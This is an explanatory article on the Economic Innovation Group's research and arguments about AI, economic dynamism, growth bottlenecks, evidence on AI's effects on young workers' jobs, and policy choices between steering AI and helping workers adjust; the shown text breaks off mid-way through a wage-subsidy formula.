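# The Economic Innovation Group on AI, economic dynamism and worker adjustment

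## What EIG is, and why it treats AI as a question of dynamism

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies why jobs, investment and new companies gather in some parts of the United States and not others. Since 2025 its economists have also written about artificial intelligence. They argue that AI's benefits depend on how well new ideas, workers and capital move through the economy. They also argue that the evidence did not show mass job loss, and that government should help workers adjust instead of directing the technology.

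Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, founded the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) in 2015 with John Lettieri and Steve Glickman, according to its *About Us* page. Glickman had been an economic adviser in the Obama administration and Lettieri a Republican Senate aide. In its launch statement, *Bipartisan Group Will Drive Policy Solutions to Catalyze Broad-Based Economic Growth*, EIG named Kevin Hassett and Jared Bernstein, economists from opposite political camps, to chair its advisory board. Most of the first backers it listed were technology investors or founders, which is relevant to its opposition to government direction of technology.

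InfluenceWatch's *Economic Innovation Group*, a profile that a conservative watchdog compiled largely from tax filings, gives the clearest account of EIG's funding. EIG took in $5.2 million in 2022 and has received more than $18.5 million over the years from the New Venture Fund, a nonprofit the watchdog places on the left. That label may mislead about the source of the money, since Parker's own foundation gave the fund money earmarked for EIG in 2017 and 2018. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended about $1.2 million over two years for EIG's work on high-skilled immigration.

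The EIG economists who write most about AI are Adam Ozimek, Nathan Goldschlag and Sarah Eckhardt. EIG's publications don't all carry the same weight. EIG endorses its formal proposals, such as the wage subsidy plan that Ozimek and Ben Glasner wrote in September 2025. In its newsletter, Agglomerations, staff argue with critics and present ideas whose details EIG may still be working out. EIG began the American Worker Project in 2024 with its own study of how workers were faring, but the project also publishes papers by outsiders. Spotlight on Poverty's *New Project Looks to Build Consensus on State of American Worker* lists Paul Krugman and the conservative economist Michael Strain among the early contributors. *Understanding AI and Productivity*, published through the project in August 2026, presents the conclusions of the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson rather than those of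 EIG.

### The long decline in startups, and a partial recovery

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) had a diagnosis of the American economy well before it wrote about AI. *Dynamism in Retreat* (2017) defines economic dynamism as the rate and scale of churn, or how fast firms start, grow, shrink and close, and how fast workers and capital move between them. The main measure is the startup rate, the share of all firms that opened within the past year. It covers only firms with at least one paid employee and a physical location, so it leaves out the self-employed.

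The startup rate fell from above 16 percent in 1977 to 8 percent in 2014. The share of firms closing each year hardly changed from 1990 on, averaging 8.4 percent, so the gap between openings and closings shrank almost entirely because fewer firms were started. From 2009 to 2011 more firms closed than opened, for the first time on record. By EIG's measure, annual job turnover also fell, from 12.4 percent in 1999 to 7.2 percent in 2015, and the share of Americans who moved to another state each year fell from at least 3 percent in the postwar decades to 1.5 percent.

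EIG argues that this matters because new firms compete with old ones for customers and staff, bring new products to market, and give workers better jobs to move to. EIG acknowledged that its 2017 report offered no new proof of cause and effect. There is some independent support from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which associates the decline in entrepreneurship with productivity 3 to 4 percent lower than if entrepreneurship had stayed at its early-1980s level. CBO traces much of the decline to recessions and slower labor force growth, neither of which a startup policy can easily undo.

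EIG puts more of the blame on policy. In its *The Case for Economic Dynamism*, Lettieri and Kenan Fikri argued that working Americans lose more from an economy that changes too slowly than from one that adapts fast. They blamed barriers that vested interests had put up at every level of government, including local opposition to building and noncompete agreements. The resulting startup agenda would mostly remove barriers to building, moving, changing jobs and opening a business.

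Startup activity has risen since 2020. EIG's Fikri and Newman put the startup rate at 8.2 percent in 2019, a little above the record low of 7.4 percent in 2010. They reported 8.9 percent for 2021, the highest since the Great Recession, although a closure rate of 9.0 percent offset the gain. In EIG's *The Year in Business Dynamism* (2024), Sarah Eckhardt counted about 142,000 business applications a month from people likely to hire, up from roughly 100,000 before the pandemic. New business locations opened at 1.45 times their earlier pace. More also closed, which she took as a further sign of health. The Center for American Progress's *Entrepreneurship, Startups, and Business Formation Are Booming* counts 480,000 new firms in each of 2022 and 2023, up from 410,000 in 2019. The economist Ryan Decker (2025) found that new firms created 1.9 million jobs a year from 2022 to 2024, the most since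 2007.

It is less clear how much of the old decline this reverses. A rate of 8.9 percent is still little more than half the 1977 figure. The latest data also look weaker for the applications that matter most for jobs, those from founders who plan to pay wages. Axios reported that these had fallen back to their pre-pandemic level in 2025 and were running lower still in 2026, even though total applications in 2025 were about 66 percent above pre-pandemic norms.

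### The growth equation and the missing growth

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses", millions of capable agents that people could assign to projects. Using these agents as researchers might not raise growth, though an economist's first reaction is that it should. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, which Goldschlag and Ozimek published with the Economic Innovation Group in February 2026, starts from the fact that the United States has already added a great many researchers and growth did not follow.

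They begin with a model that Paul Romer published in 1990 and that later helped win him a Nobel Prize. Its central equation is

g = δ × H_A

where g is the growth rate of output, H_A is the number of researchers, and δ is their efficiency, meaning how much growth each one yields. The equation gives a growth *rate* because Romer assumed that researchers build on everything already known. As the stock of ideas grows, the same number of people produce more new ones, and growth stays steady.

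If 100 researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, each accounts for 0.02 percentage points. If the number of researchers rises to 400 and growth stays at 2 percent, each accounts for 0.005 points, so efficiency has fallen by three quarters. Similarly, the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth was weak. If Romer's equation is right, the only remaining explanation is that research efficiency fell.

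Nick Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb drew that conclusion and found support for it industry by industry. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Goldschlag and Ozimek write that keeping up that pace now takes 18 times the research input it took in 1971. (Bloom and his coauthors measure input as research spending divided by the cost of a skilled worker.) On this view, ideas are getting harder to find. That would be encouraging for AI in a way, because if each researcher achieves less, the remedy is vastly more researchers, and AI might supply them.

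Goldschlag has a stake in the rival account, as a coauthor of the study behind it. With Teresa Fort, Jack Liang, Peter Schott and Nikolas Zolas he followed the research spending, patents and growth of American employer businesses outside farming over more than four decades. In simplified form, their approach splits the path from research to growth into two steps:

ideas = ideas per research dollar × research dollars

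firm growth = growth per idea × ideas + a trend common to all firms

They found that firms get at least as many ideas per dollar as they used to, and that growth per idea has been fairly stable, but that the common trend fell. That decline can hide the benefits of research. In a hypothetical example, ideas add 1 percentage point to growth and the trend adds 3, for a total of 4 percent. Research later doubles the contribution of ideas to 2 points, but the trend drops to 1, so growth falls to 3 percent even though research is as productive as ever.

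The Fort study does not examine what caused the downward trend, so the essay draws on other research for possible causes. One is slower diffusion of ideas from the firms that have them first to other firms. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates showed that such a slowdown fits several facts at once, including higher concentration, higher markups and fewer new firms. Another is demography. Fatih Karahan, Benjamin Pugsley and Ayşegül Şahin found that slower growth in the labor supply was an important reason for the fall in the startup rate. A third is rent-seeking, in which established firms use political influence to hold off competitors. Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti found that market leaders were much more likely to have political connections and much less likely to innovate. Federal regulation by itself is an unlikely cause, since Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found in earlier work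 that it could not explain the decline.

Goldschlag and Ozimek argue that if these are the real constraints, many new ideas from AI might not automatically produce a boom. But they accept that AI could raise growth, both through its ideas and by making goods and services cheaper, and that it might help with the bottlenecks themselves. They claim only that important bottlenecks will remain.

### Whether AI could clear the bottlenecks itself

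The essay's own evidence creates a difficulty for its argument. If growth per idea has not fallen, more ideas should still mean more growth. In the invented example from earlier, if AI multiplied ideas tenfold, their contribution would rise from 2 points to 20, and the lost points of trend would hardly matter. Evidence that other factors are slowly reducing growth therefore doesn't show that a very large increase in ideas would fail to raise it.

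EIG's best reply would be that the calculation stretches the estimate too far. The Fort study in effect measures how firms with more ideas grow relative to firms with fewer, and part of that growth is taken from rivals. When every firm gets the same large increase in ideas, that part cancels out. But this reply also weakens the case against Bloom. The essay does not rule out the possibility that new ideas have become less useful to the economy as a whole while still helping one firm beat another. If so, growth per idea would look stable, and the loss would appear in the trend common to all firms.

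Some growth economists reach a cautious forecast by another route. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's coauthors, and Christopher Tonetti treat production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest link limits the whole. If a job consists of ten equal steps and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the job goes at most ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. If AI does the same for 99 of 100 steps, the limit is a hundredfold. The speedup therefore depends heavily on the last few steps. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in their results output would be 4 percent higher by 2040, and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100.

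Coey doubts that the model captures what is new about AI. In it, ideas raise productivity across all tasks alike, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them up. It treats all ideas as one stock, which leaves no room for AI that improves AI. And it rests on data from the past 40 years or so. New ideas arrive in the model according to

dQ/dt = q × R^λ × Q^φ

where Q is the stock of ideas, R is research effort and q is a constant. (Romer's equation is the special case in which λ and φ both equal one. When φ is below one, a growing stock of ideas makes each further percentage point of growth harder to get, which is roughly Bloom's finding.) AI could raise φ by helping scientists recombine earlier work, and λ by helping them choose better experiments. A forecast that holds both at their historical values assumes away much of what the optimists expect.

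Two more of his suggestions concern labor. One is that machines and people may work together on the same bottleneck task, so that better machines make the people faster. The other is that AI may amount to a new kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment. This second possibility is also relevant to EIG's list, because if a new firm can use software where it once needed staff, slow growth of the labor supply is less of an obstacle to starting one. Coey proposes modeling these possibilities and acknowledges that he has not built the model.

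Jones and Tonetti worry about bottlenecks in tasks within production, while Goldschlag and Ozimek worry mostly about bottlenecks between firms, so removing one kind would not necessarily remove the other. Goldschlag and Ozimek also assume from the start that AI will have the abilities of a genius, so even very strong evidence that AI can do research would not refute them unless it also showed that the results spread.

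The optimists have an argument on that point too. A reader commenting under the essay observed that one AI system can pass all it has learned to another in seconds by copying its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A lagging firm can rent the same model as the market leader, but it may not be able to use it as well. Electric power began to enter American factories in the 1890s, overtook steam around 1920 and finished replacing it only in the 1940s, as Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee. Syverson argues more generally that firms have to retrain staff and redesign their processes before they benefit from such a technology. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives and found that adoption was already wide but shallow. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and new demand, and less from cutting costs, which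 slightly weakens the case for cheaper production as the main route to growth. Even AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote defending the view that AI will change the economy gradually, makes an exception for a break such as recursive self-improvement, where AI speeds up its own development.

### What the data could settle

Productivity figures so far fit several explanations. Syverson puts growth in output per hour at about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and about 2.2 percent since mid-2022. Over a decade, the difference would leave income per person 7 percent higher. But the acceleration began when AI investment was still small, and its start coincides with the rebound in business formation and job switching, which EIG could fairly cite as support for its emphasis on dynamism. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading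 the Data* offers a more mundane explanation, that firms were shedding workers they had kept through 2020 and 2021.

Industries that adopted AI more saw a larger pickup in their contribution to productivity growth, but Syverson could not rule out chance. Measured productivity can dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the J-curve, because accountants record the cost of reorganizing a firm around AI but not the value of the reorganization. With earlier technologies, this understatement could last more than a decade, so a few more years of slow productivity growth would not prove the skeptics right.

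Firm-level data would be a better test. If AI speeds diffusion, the widening productivity gap between leading firms and the rest should begin to narrow, and firms should again expand more when they innovate. If the gap keeps widening while patents and research output rise sharply, Goldschlag and Ozimek will look right. Extending the Fort study through the AI years would show whether the common trend has reversed.

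The startup rate may become harder to interpret. It counts only firms with employees, and AI may be one reason so many new founders plan to hire nobody. Even if many of these one-person companies were productive, EIG's favorite statistic could show a further loss of dynamism.

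## Has AI been costing jobs? EIG's case against alarm

EIG's claim that AI had not yet cost many jobs rests mainly on Eckhardt and Goldschlag's *AI and Jobs*, from August 2025. The two economists used the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to check whether workers in the jobs AI could affect most were doing worse than everyone else.

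The survey has no questions about AI, so they scored each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how many of its tasks AI could do or assist with, and sorted occupations into five equal groups. Their main score comes from Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, who asked roughly 2,000 online gig workers how various uses of AI relate to the abilities that jobs require. Genetic counselors and financial examiners score near the top, while dancers and construction helpers score near the bottom. A high score can mean that AI makes workers more productive or that it could replace them.

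Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated most of their tests with four other scores. Michael Webb's measures how far AI patents overlap with job descriptions. Tyna Eloundou and her coauthors instead judged whether a language model could halve the time a task takes:

exposure = (tasks the model could speed up alone + ½ × tasks that need additional tools) / all tasks

If an occupation has 20 tasks, and a model could speed up 6 alone and another 8 only with additional tools, its exposure is (6 + 8/2) / 20, or 0.5. Eloundou's team made one version of this measure with human ratings and another with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4.

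On the main measure of AI exposure, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. Displaced workers might leave the labor force or change occupations instead of becoming unemployed, so Eckhardt and Goldschlag checked for both. The most exposed workers were the least likely to leave the labor force within a year. They were changing occupations no more than before the pandemic, and moves into less exposed work were below their 2018 level. Employment in the industries with the most exposed workers had also grown steadily since the pandemic. This is evidence against another possibility, that firms use AI to give one skilled, exposed worker the tasks of two junior ones, who then lose their jobs.

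Two of the five scores showed a small relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers, about 0.2 percentage points with the GPT-4 version of Eloundou's score and 0.3 with one by Andrea Eisfeldt and coauthors.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag acknowledged that exposed workers already have more education, higher pay and lower unemployment, and that any of these could explain why they have fared differently from other workers. A slump in construction, for example, would raise unemployment in the least exposed group and could hide losses from AI in the most exposed one. They also thought AI might not have spread far enough to have a noticeable effect, since only about 9 percent of firms used it to produce goods or services.

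### How far AI has spread

The official adoption rate has roughly doubled since then, although much of the increase comes from a change in the survey's wording. The rate was 10 percent in September 2025. In November the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the rate jumped to 17.3 percent, as Goldschlag reported in December. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, and at 37 percent for firms with at least 250 employees.

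The share of firms using AI understates the share of workers who use it, because large firms are more likely to adopt it. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites a household survey in which over 40 percent of employed people used generative AI at work. Low adoption therefore explains the lack of job losses less well than it did in 2025.

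Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, cites Census research in which more than 95 percent of firms said AI had not changed their headcount, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. About 44 percent of firms using AI said it assisted their workers, and 10 percent said it replaced tasks. He warns that such answers will become less reliable as firms make other changes alongside AI and lose track of which change had which effect.

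### The payroll evidence on young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reached a more worrying result using records from the payroll company ADP. They first published it in August 2025, the same month as EIG's study, and their latest version runs to June 2026. They follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms and use the GPT-4 version of Eloundou's score.

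Like EIG, they found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6 percent overall. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the three least exposed. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed groups (1 − 89/110). That shortfall was 15 percent in the data to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

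The losses seem to come from firms hiring fewer young people, since departures fell at least as much in exposed jobs as elsewhere. They are also concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to automate tasks, which is harder to explain by a general slump.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. In their main regression, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations falls 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The figure drops to 9 points once they account for how many college graduates each occupation employs. The larger figure is better if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn in college, because accounting for education then removes part of AI's own effect. The smaller figure is better if graduates have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI.

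### The replies EIG published

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), a guest post EIG published in January 2026, replies to an earlier version of the payroll study. Zanna Iscenko is AI and economy lead at Google, which sells AI, and Fabien Curto Millet is Google's chief economist.

Iscenko and Curto Millet's main objection is that the decline began too early for AI to be a likely cause. Using more than 238 million online job postings, they found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, but ChatGPT did not come out until November. Almost half of the employment decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had occurred by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with security assurances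 for companies. Iscenko and Curto Millet think it implausible that firms had reorganized around AI so quickly.

They also explain why a general hiring slowdown would hit the youngest group hardest. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and firms hire nobody and dismiss nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the 22-to-25 group, and no new 22-year-olds replace them, so the group shrinks by a quarter. Each older group gains as many people from the group below as it loses, so its size doesn't change.

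This arithmetic explains why young workers lose out when hiring falls, but not why hiring fell more in exposed jobs. AI could be a cause of that larger drop as easily as interest rates could.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation and found that accounting for rates barely changed their estimate. Exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to rates, partly because construction is very sensitive and barely exposed. The test is imperfect because its measure of rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods industries. The gap also kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked, which is stronger evidence against the explanation. The gap doesn't look like the unwinding of a pandemic boom either. Young workers in exposed jobs gained ground in 2020, but they had lost it by November 2022 and have since fallen about 17 points below where they started.

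On timing, however, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 note by the payroll researchers, makes a partial concession. It reports that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 with controls for changes affecting each firm as a whole, and it accepts that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier drop. This supports the Google economists' argument, but evidence that AI was too immature to cost jobs in 2022 does little to show whether it cost jobs in 2025 or 2026.

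In *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, from March 2026, Ozimek and Goldschlag compared recent graduates with young people without degrees by their employment rate, the share of all 22- to 25-year-olds who have a job. It had fallen for both groups, and if anything slightly more for those without degrees. Unemployment had risen more for graduates, which seemed to point to AI, but the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, and many non-graduates had stopped looking. AI might be replacing some call center and data entry workers, but those jobs made up only 2.7 and 0.2 percent of young workers' employment. Ozimek and Goldschlag concluded that the main puzzle was why employment was weak among young people of every kind.

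A later EIG essay, *Smells Like Teen Unemployment*, extends the argument to teenagers. Their unemployment rate had risen 4 percentage points from its post-pandemic low, compared with 1.5 points for recent graduates, yet at most 8 percent of teenagers worked in the occupations most exposed to AI. The comparison is weaker than it looks because teenage employment had surged after the pandemic and, as the essay acknowledges, had only fallen back to its earlier level.

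A reader of the March essay raised a better objection. A graduate who can't find an office job may take one that doesn't need a degree, displacing someone who has no lower-level job to move to. AI could then hurt non-graduates without directly affecting the work they do. The payroll data are consistent with this, since young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew, and displaced graduates may have taken some of those jobs. Non-graduates also do exposed work beyond call centers and data entry. Among occupations with few college graduates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed. The falling employment rate of non-graduates is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't costing jobs.

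Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an effect of AI. In April 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that chief executives had stopped refilling some junior posts because they assumed AI would soon do the work. EIG's essay on teenagers distinguishes hiring freezes caused by uncertainty about AI from AI replacing tasks. The distinction is fair because a freeze based on expectations could reverse if they prove wrong, although the result is the same for someone looking for a first job.

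The diagnosis also affects what young people choose to study. EIG has written about anxiety over AI as well. Goldschlag asked in October 2025 what explains people's views about AI, and in May 2026 he and Eckhardt wrote about a Lumina Foundation-Gallup poll. EIG highlighted the poll's finding that 42 percent of bachelor's students had reconsidered their choice of degree because of AI.

### Why the survey and the payrolls disagree

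The CPS is too small to settle the question about young workers. It covers about 65,000 households a month, and very few include, say, a 23-year-old programmer. Goldschlag himself calls it inappropriate for studying workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations. Chandar had also found little effect in the CPS before he turned to payroll data. He told Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, that the main advantage of the ADP data was being able to follow millions of workers every month.

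Even with a larger sample, the CPS would still classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who waited tables and now wants to be a programmer would count as an unemployed waiter. Someone who has never worked has no occupation and is left out of EIG's chart of young workers. Eckhardt and Goldschlag considered this negligible because such people are less than 1 percent of workers aged 22 to 27. But most of the changes in unemployment they were looking for are also smaller than one percentage point. If AI mainly stops people from getting a first job, their test is likely to miss much of the harm.

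The payroll data have a different weakness. They cover a fixed set of mostly larger firms, so a young worker's move to a startup would look like a lost job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a much larger Census survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the payrolls and only 2 in the survey. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agreed, at 23 and 21 points. They differed mainly in education, health and public administration. The payroll result therefore looks fairly solid for white-collar industries, but applying the 19 percent figure to the whole country would be a mistake.

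Other evidence mostly supports a modest effect limited to the young. In a Dallas Fed analysis, *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found a link between AI exposure and lower employment only for younger workers. The drop came mainly from fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the labor force, and it had only a slight effect on total unemployment. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Lee Tucker found less early-career hiring in exposed sectors right after ChatGPT's release, though some of the decline may have started earlier. AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* reports no solid evidence of displacement in Norway, where researchers could follow every employee to March 2025.

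### The human touch

Ozimek also considers what happens if AI becomes able to do most jobs. In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* (February 2026), he points out that people still do many jobs that machines could have taken over long ago. Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895, but bars and hotels still hire pianists, and the United States has more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, the most since at least 1850. Restaurants have had tablets for ordering and paying since 2013, but there are still 1.9 million waiters, apparently because customers value being served by a person.

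He adds that the human touch seems to be a normal good, meaning people buy more of it as their incomes rise. If AI makes the country richer, people will spend more on restaurants, personal trainers and handmade goods, and this will replace some of the lost work. Where the new jobs pay badly, he would subsidize the wages.

Ozimek concedes that none of this rules out rapid and disruptive change. Many jobs involve no human touch, and even where customers like it, they may give it up if a machine is much cheaper or better, as happened when sound films arrived and cinemas dismissed their musicians. Workers who lose one career to automation might also move into another that AI soon automates.

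The example of musicians is less comforting given population growth. A reader commented under the essay that the number of musicians has grown about two and a half times since 1900, while the population has grown more than four and a half times. There are now roughly half as many musicians per person as in 1900. Recordings did not abolish the occupation, but they may well have kept it much smaller than it would have been.

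It isn't enough for the human touch to be a normal good either. If spending on it rises 5 percent whenever income rises 10 percent, it is a normal good, but its share of all spending shrinks as people get richer. For human services to make up for large losses elsewhere, demand for them would probably have to grow faster than income, and Ozimek acknowledges that empirical evidence is hard to find. His examples make it likely that some demand for human work will survive, but they don't show how many people it could employ or at what pay.

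### Whether “not yet” still holds

For the workforce as a whole, EIG's conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin. SIEPR reran Eckhardt and Goldschlag's code on data into 2026 and found that unemployment since 2022 had risen 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. Comparison with the original figures suggests that since early 2025 unemployment has risen by almost half a point among the most exposed and fallen slightly among the least exposed. SIEPR reads the totals as a sign of a generally softening labor market, which is reasonable, but the recent trend differs from the one EIG reported in 2025.

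It is no longer safe to say that AI has not yet cost young workers in exposed occupations jobs, though nobody has proved that AI is the cause of their troubles. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) attributes young people's troubles to a general slowdown in hiring, which would hurt new entrants first with or without AI. But the same bank's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* links nearly half of the rise in young people's unemployment in the bank's district to AI's effect on demand for jobs.

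Customer service is a partial test of Ozimek's optimism because the job involves talking to people. In the payroll data that SIEPR reviewed, employment of early-career customer service representatives had fallen since ChatGPT's release, while employment of older ones had held fairly steady or grown. The occupation as a whole has not collapsed, but if AI helped cause the early-career decline, customers' preference for talking to a person has not protected those workers.

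The payroll figures stop in June 2026, so they don't cover any effect newer AI systems have had on hiring since. EIG's test would count against its position if unemployment among the most exposed workers were clearly higher than among other workers for several quarters, on most of the five scores. Layoffs of experienced workers would be another warning sign. Fortune (2026) reported in June that employment was also shrinking among exposed workers aged 31 to 34, by 1.7 percent a year, although the fuller payroll analysis in August found no clear gap at that age. For the youngest workers, the best test will come when firms start hiring freely again. If entry-level jobs in exposed occupations recover along with other jobs, EIG's doubts about AI as the cause will look justified, but if they don't, a general hiring slowdown will no longer be a good explanation.

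## Help workers adjust or steer the technology?

If AI does put people out of work, the government could try to influence which kinds of AI companies build, which is often called steering, or it could leave the technology alone and help the people it hurts. EIG's economists favor helping people. Goldschlag argued against steering in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* (June 2025).

People who favor steering worry about so-so technologies, which replace workers but raise productivity too little to create jobs elsewhere. Normally a firm that automates uses the savings to expand, raise pay or cut prices, all of which create demand for workers somewhere. Self-checkout is the usual example of a so-so technology. Shoppers do the cashier's work themselves, and the store saves too little to hire anyone else.

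Goldschlag argued that to discourage such technologies without losing better ones, a regulator would have to predict whether a tool will help workers or replace them, how much it will raise productivity and employment, and what later inventions it might lead to. The same tool can either help or replace workers, since a worker might use AI to proofread marketing copy or to write all of it. Productivity is hard to measure even afterward, and new jobs may appear at a firm's suppliers or customers. Later inventions are the hardest to foresee. Theodore Maiman, who invented the laser, was still looking for medical uses for it years later and called it "a solution seeking a problem".

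A regulator who could predict all this might still write bad rules. Training leading models takes so much computing power, data, energy and expensive talent that few firms can do it, and those firms know more about the technology than officials do. Goldschlag expects them to shape the rules in ways that shut out newcomers. This fits EIG's older view that vested interests hold back new firms, but it counts more against some kinds of regulation than against steering in general. A licensing system would give the largest labs more chances to keep rivals out than a research grant or a tax change would.

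### The case for pro-worker AI

Three MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, make the fullest case for steering in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026). They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise pays well only if it is useful and scarce. Air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, largely because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days.

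They illustrate the idea with imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. A tool that guided untrained people through repairs would let airlines stop paying for mechanics' skills. An assistant that helped trained mechanics diagnose harder faults would be better for mechanics, though it might let novices compete with veterans. A tool that taught mechanics to service spacecraft would create demand for expertise that hardly anyone has yet. Only technologies that create new tasks, as the third tool does, count as unambiguously pro-worker. Such technologies have been important in the past, since more than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

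Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why companies may build too little of this. One is that automation can be profitable even when it makes a firm less productive. Suppose a team produces $100 of value and the workers keep $40 because they are hard to replace. If a machine cuts the total to $90 but lets the firm pay only $15 for labor, the owners' share rises from $60 to $75. In practice, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have found that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. AI developers also tend to build on what they already sell, which is mostly automation software, and many of them are committed to building machines that outdo people at everything. The tax code also taxes hiring more heavily than investment in software.

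They also think AI is better suited to collaboration than to automation, because a tool must be nearly flawless to replace a worker but not to advise one. This argument weakens as AI systems become more reliable at finishing work alone.

Most of their nine policy proposals would change incentives rather than forbid anything. Government pays for nearly half of American health care and most schooling, so it could buy AI tools that support nurses and teachers. The proposals would also direct research grants toward collaboration between people and AI, equalize taxes on labor and machines, enforce antitrust law and loosen occupational licensing. Workers would get more say over how employers use AI and more control over how their expertise is used to train it. Several of these ideas avoid Goldschlag's objection. Equalizing taxes doesn't require predicting which tools will be so-so, and looser licensing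 is close to EIG's own program of removing barriers.

Goldschlag accepts that government helped create the internet, GPS and mRNA vaccines. But he distinguishes funding research from directing AI, since nobody reviewing a grant application asks how the invention will affect demand for labor. That describes current practice but doesn't show that it can't change. He notes that the National Science Foundation sets strategic priorities, and these could include how people and AI can work well together. Government has also influenced which technologies employers adopt. After a 2009 law rewarded hospitals for using electronic health records and penalized those that did not, adoption rose from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all of them in under a decade. Goldschlag's distinction would be easier to defend if it rested on the consequences of mistakes, since a bad prohibition can prevent an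 invention that nobody will know they have missed, while a bad grant wastes money.

The economist Joshua Gans objects to the concept of pro-worker AI. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a skill may reduce what the skill pays. Universal schooling reduced the advantage of the few who could already read and write, but it is not generally considered bad for workers. Gans also argues that the policy proposals don't follow from any identified market failure. This is only partly fair, because tax reform does follow from a bias in the tax code. The proposal to build AI expertise in government is less clearly tied to a market failure, and the claim that firms neglect pro-worker tools rests on what Acemoglu and colleagues call an "informal assessment". The case for removing the tax bias is much stronger than the case for having officials judge which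 tools are good for workers.

State legislatures have begun to steer AI more bluntly. According to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), Illinois barred AI from replacing community college faculty and mental health professionals in 2025, and other states are considering similar laws for teachers, media workers and truck drivers. These laws are partly meant to keep consumers safe, but they may end up protecting whichever occupations lobby best, much like the capture Goldschlag fears from AI labs.

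### The telephone operators

Goldschlag draws an alternative to steering from a study by the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross. Telephone operator was once one of the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the country's telephone network, and most of the operators' jobs disappeared. Years later, women who had been operators when the switches arrived were less likely to be working, and those who had found new jobs tended to be in lower-paying occupations. Younger women who might once have become operators did not suffer in the same way, because other local employers hired them without wages falling much.

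Goldschlag is glad that the government did not stop the switches, which led to the digital ones that modern telecommunications depends on. He concludes that policy should reduce the harm to people already in the affected jobs and help them move to other industries. Because nobody knows how disruptive AI will be, he also wants policies that would be a good idea whatever happens.

The telephone precedent is only partly reassuring. Mechanical switching eliminated one occupation, while AI could affect many at once, leaving displaced workers fewer jobs to move into. AI may also harm different people. In the payroll data on AI, older workers in exposed occupations have mostly kept their jobs, while employment has fallen among those aged 22 to 25. If AI is the cause, the people losing out so far are those looking for a first job. That group did fine in the telephone case, and help aimed at incumbent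 workers would miss them.

### The 80-80 wage subsidy

EIG's most developed proposal is the wage subsidy in Glasner and Ozimek's *How to end low-wage work forever* (2025). They did not design it mainly for AI, but it fits Goldschlag's rule because it would raise low pay whatever happens to technology. The government would add to each paycheck according to

subsidy per hour = 0.8 × (target wage − employer's wage)

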